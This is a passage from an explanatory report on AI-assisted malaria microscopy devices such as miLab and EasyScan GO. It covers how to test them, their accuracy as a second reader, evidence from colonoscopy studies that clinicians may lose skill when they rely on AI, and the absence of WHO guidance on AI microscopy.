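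Existing slide collections can be used to test EasyScan GO but not miLab, which makes its own films. Abdel Hamid and colleagues want miLab tested on WHO's examination slides, but a ready-made slide would bypass the smearing and staining, even if the device could scan it. A proper test panel for miLab would need to be made up of blood samples, and the Spanish laboratory's failed runs suggest that blood a few days old may not be good enough. Reference laboratories may have to send staff to test the device with fresh samples, or accept that stored images test only the software.

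A common test for the software would also let buyers compare products. *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on malaria* (2023), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, proposes a standard benchmark for AI malaria detection, but it is for information only. Von Bahr and colleagues also call for rules on how developers should update software that clinics already use.

### The machine as a second reader

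An automated microscope could act as a second reader in a clinic with only one microscopist. No one seems to have run a trial of this for malaria, although Addae and colleagues come close to proposing it when they call miLab an "essential adjunct" to existing diagnosis. A second reader of this kind would help only if the machine and the person miss different infections.

The percentages published in the Spanish study imply that 347 samples had a valid result from both miLab and the microscopist, and that 282 of these tested positive by PCR.

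| Rule for calling a sample positive | Infections found (of 282) | False positives (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopist alone | 177 | 0 |
| miLab after expert review | 178 | 3 |
| Either one is positive | 192 | 3 |
| Both are positive | 163 | 0 |

With miLab as a second reader, the laboratory would have found 15 more infections than the microscopist alone, an increase of about 8%. miLab identified nine of these on its own, and the other six also needed an expert to review its images. Both methods missed the same 90 infections. The gain was larger in Ghana, where miLab and expert-checked microscopy together found every infection.

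This arrangement improves accuracy but saves no labour, since a person still reads every slide and someone has to settle the disagreements. The reader and the machine disagreed on 32 of the Spanish samples, or about one in 11. The arrangement also works only if the reader records a result before seeing the machine's. A reader who knows that the machine found nothing may search less carefully, and the two would then start to miss the same infections.

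A clinic that wants to save labour would have the machine read every slide and a person review only the positive results. In the London trial of EasyScan GO, that would have meant reviewing slides from 221 of 1,202 travellers. A good reviewer could have removed most of the false positives, but the 14 infections the machine missed would have gone undetected.

### Losing the skill to check

A person can catch the machine's errors only if they can still read a slide. Nobody seems to have measured whether malaria slide readers lose skill when they work with automated microscopes, so the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the live video as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

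Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

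The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed over those six months, such as the mix of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution about blaming AI alone.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

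| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse after using AI than before. However, some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained about two years of experience, which could hide a loss. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish doctors' adjusted figure of 0.69.

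Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

That would be only partly reassuring for malaria. If an automated microscope ran out of cartridges, the clinic's reader would need to be skilled that day, not after months of renewed practice. miLab also does more of the work than the colonoscopy software, since its operator need not search for parasites at all, while the doctor still has to search the bowel. Abdel Hamid and colleagues think miLab's images could be useful for teaching, and reviewing them gives practice in telling parasites from artefacts, but not in searching a film.

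As a precaution, staff could read a few slides by hand each week before looking at the machine's result. Ten a week would give a reader about 500 slides of practice a year, and disagreements would reveal some infections the machine had missed.

### How much testing in ordinary clinics?

Von Bahr and colleagues looked for studies of AI microscopy in primary health care laboratories, for any condition. They searched four databases in October 2024, screened 3,403 papers and included 22, of which eight were about malaria. Even eight overstates how often researchers have tested the devices in ordinary clinics, because a study could qualify without taking place in one. The review counted a laboratory as primary care if it used simple sample preparation and needed no pathologist on site. Three of the eight malaria studies had only 27 to 35 samples, and one of those three was Horning's test of EasyScan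 GO on WHO's archive slides.

The other five took samples from patients at clinics and field sites in Peru, Sudan, Malawi, Ethiopia, Ghana and the 11 countries of the EasyScan GO study. According to von Bahr and colleagues, people verified the software's results in the Ethiopian and Ghanaian trial, so its accuracy figures may not be those of miLab alone. Of the 22 studies, only the Sudanese trial reported results both with and without human verification. The two newer miLab evaluations, from Spain and Ghana's Ashanti region, ran the device in central laboratories.

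WHO does not seem to have made any recommendation on AI microscopy. WHO's *Diagnostic testing* covers microscopy and rapid tests but doesn't mention AI. The updated recommendations listed in the latest malaria guidelines, which replaced the August 2025 edition, all concern drugs and vaccines. WHO's October 2025 list of new and planned guidance doesn't include AI microscopy either (WHO, 2025).

WHO (2021) recommends that a quality assurance programme support both microscopy and rapid tests. If automated microscopes count as microscopy, they need such a programme too, but the one WHO describes for microscopy consists largely of training, grading and supervising people. Rapid tests offer a closer model. WHO tested them in eight laboratory rounds, the last in 2016–2018, and published how each product performed. Similar testing of automated microscopes, with failed runs counted and no expert correcting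 the results, would show health ministries how much human help each device needs.
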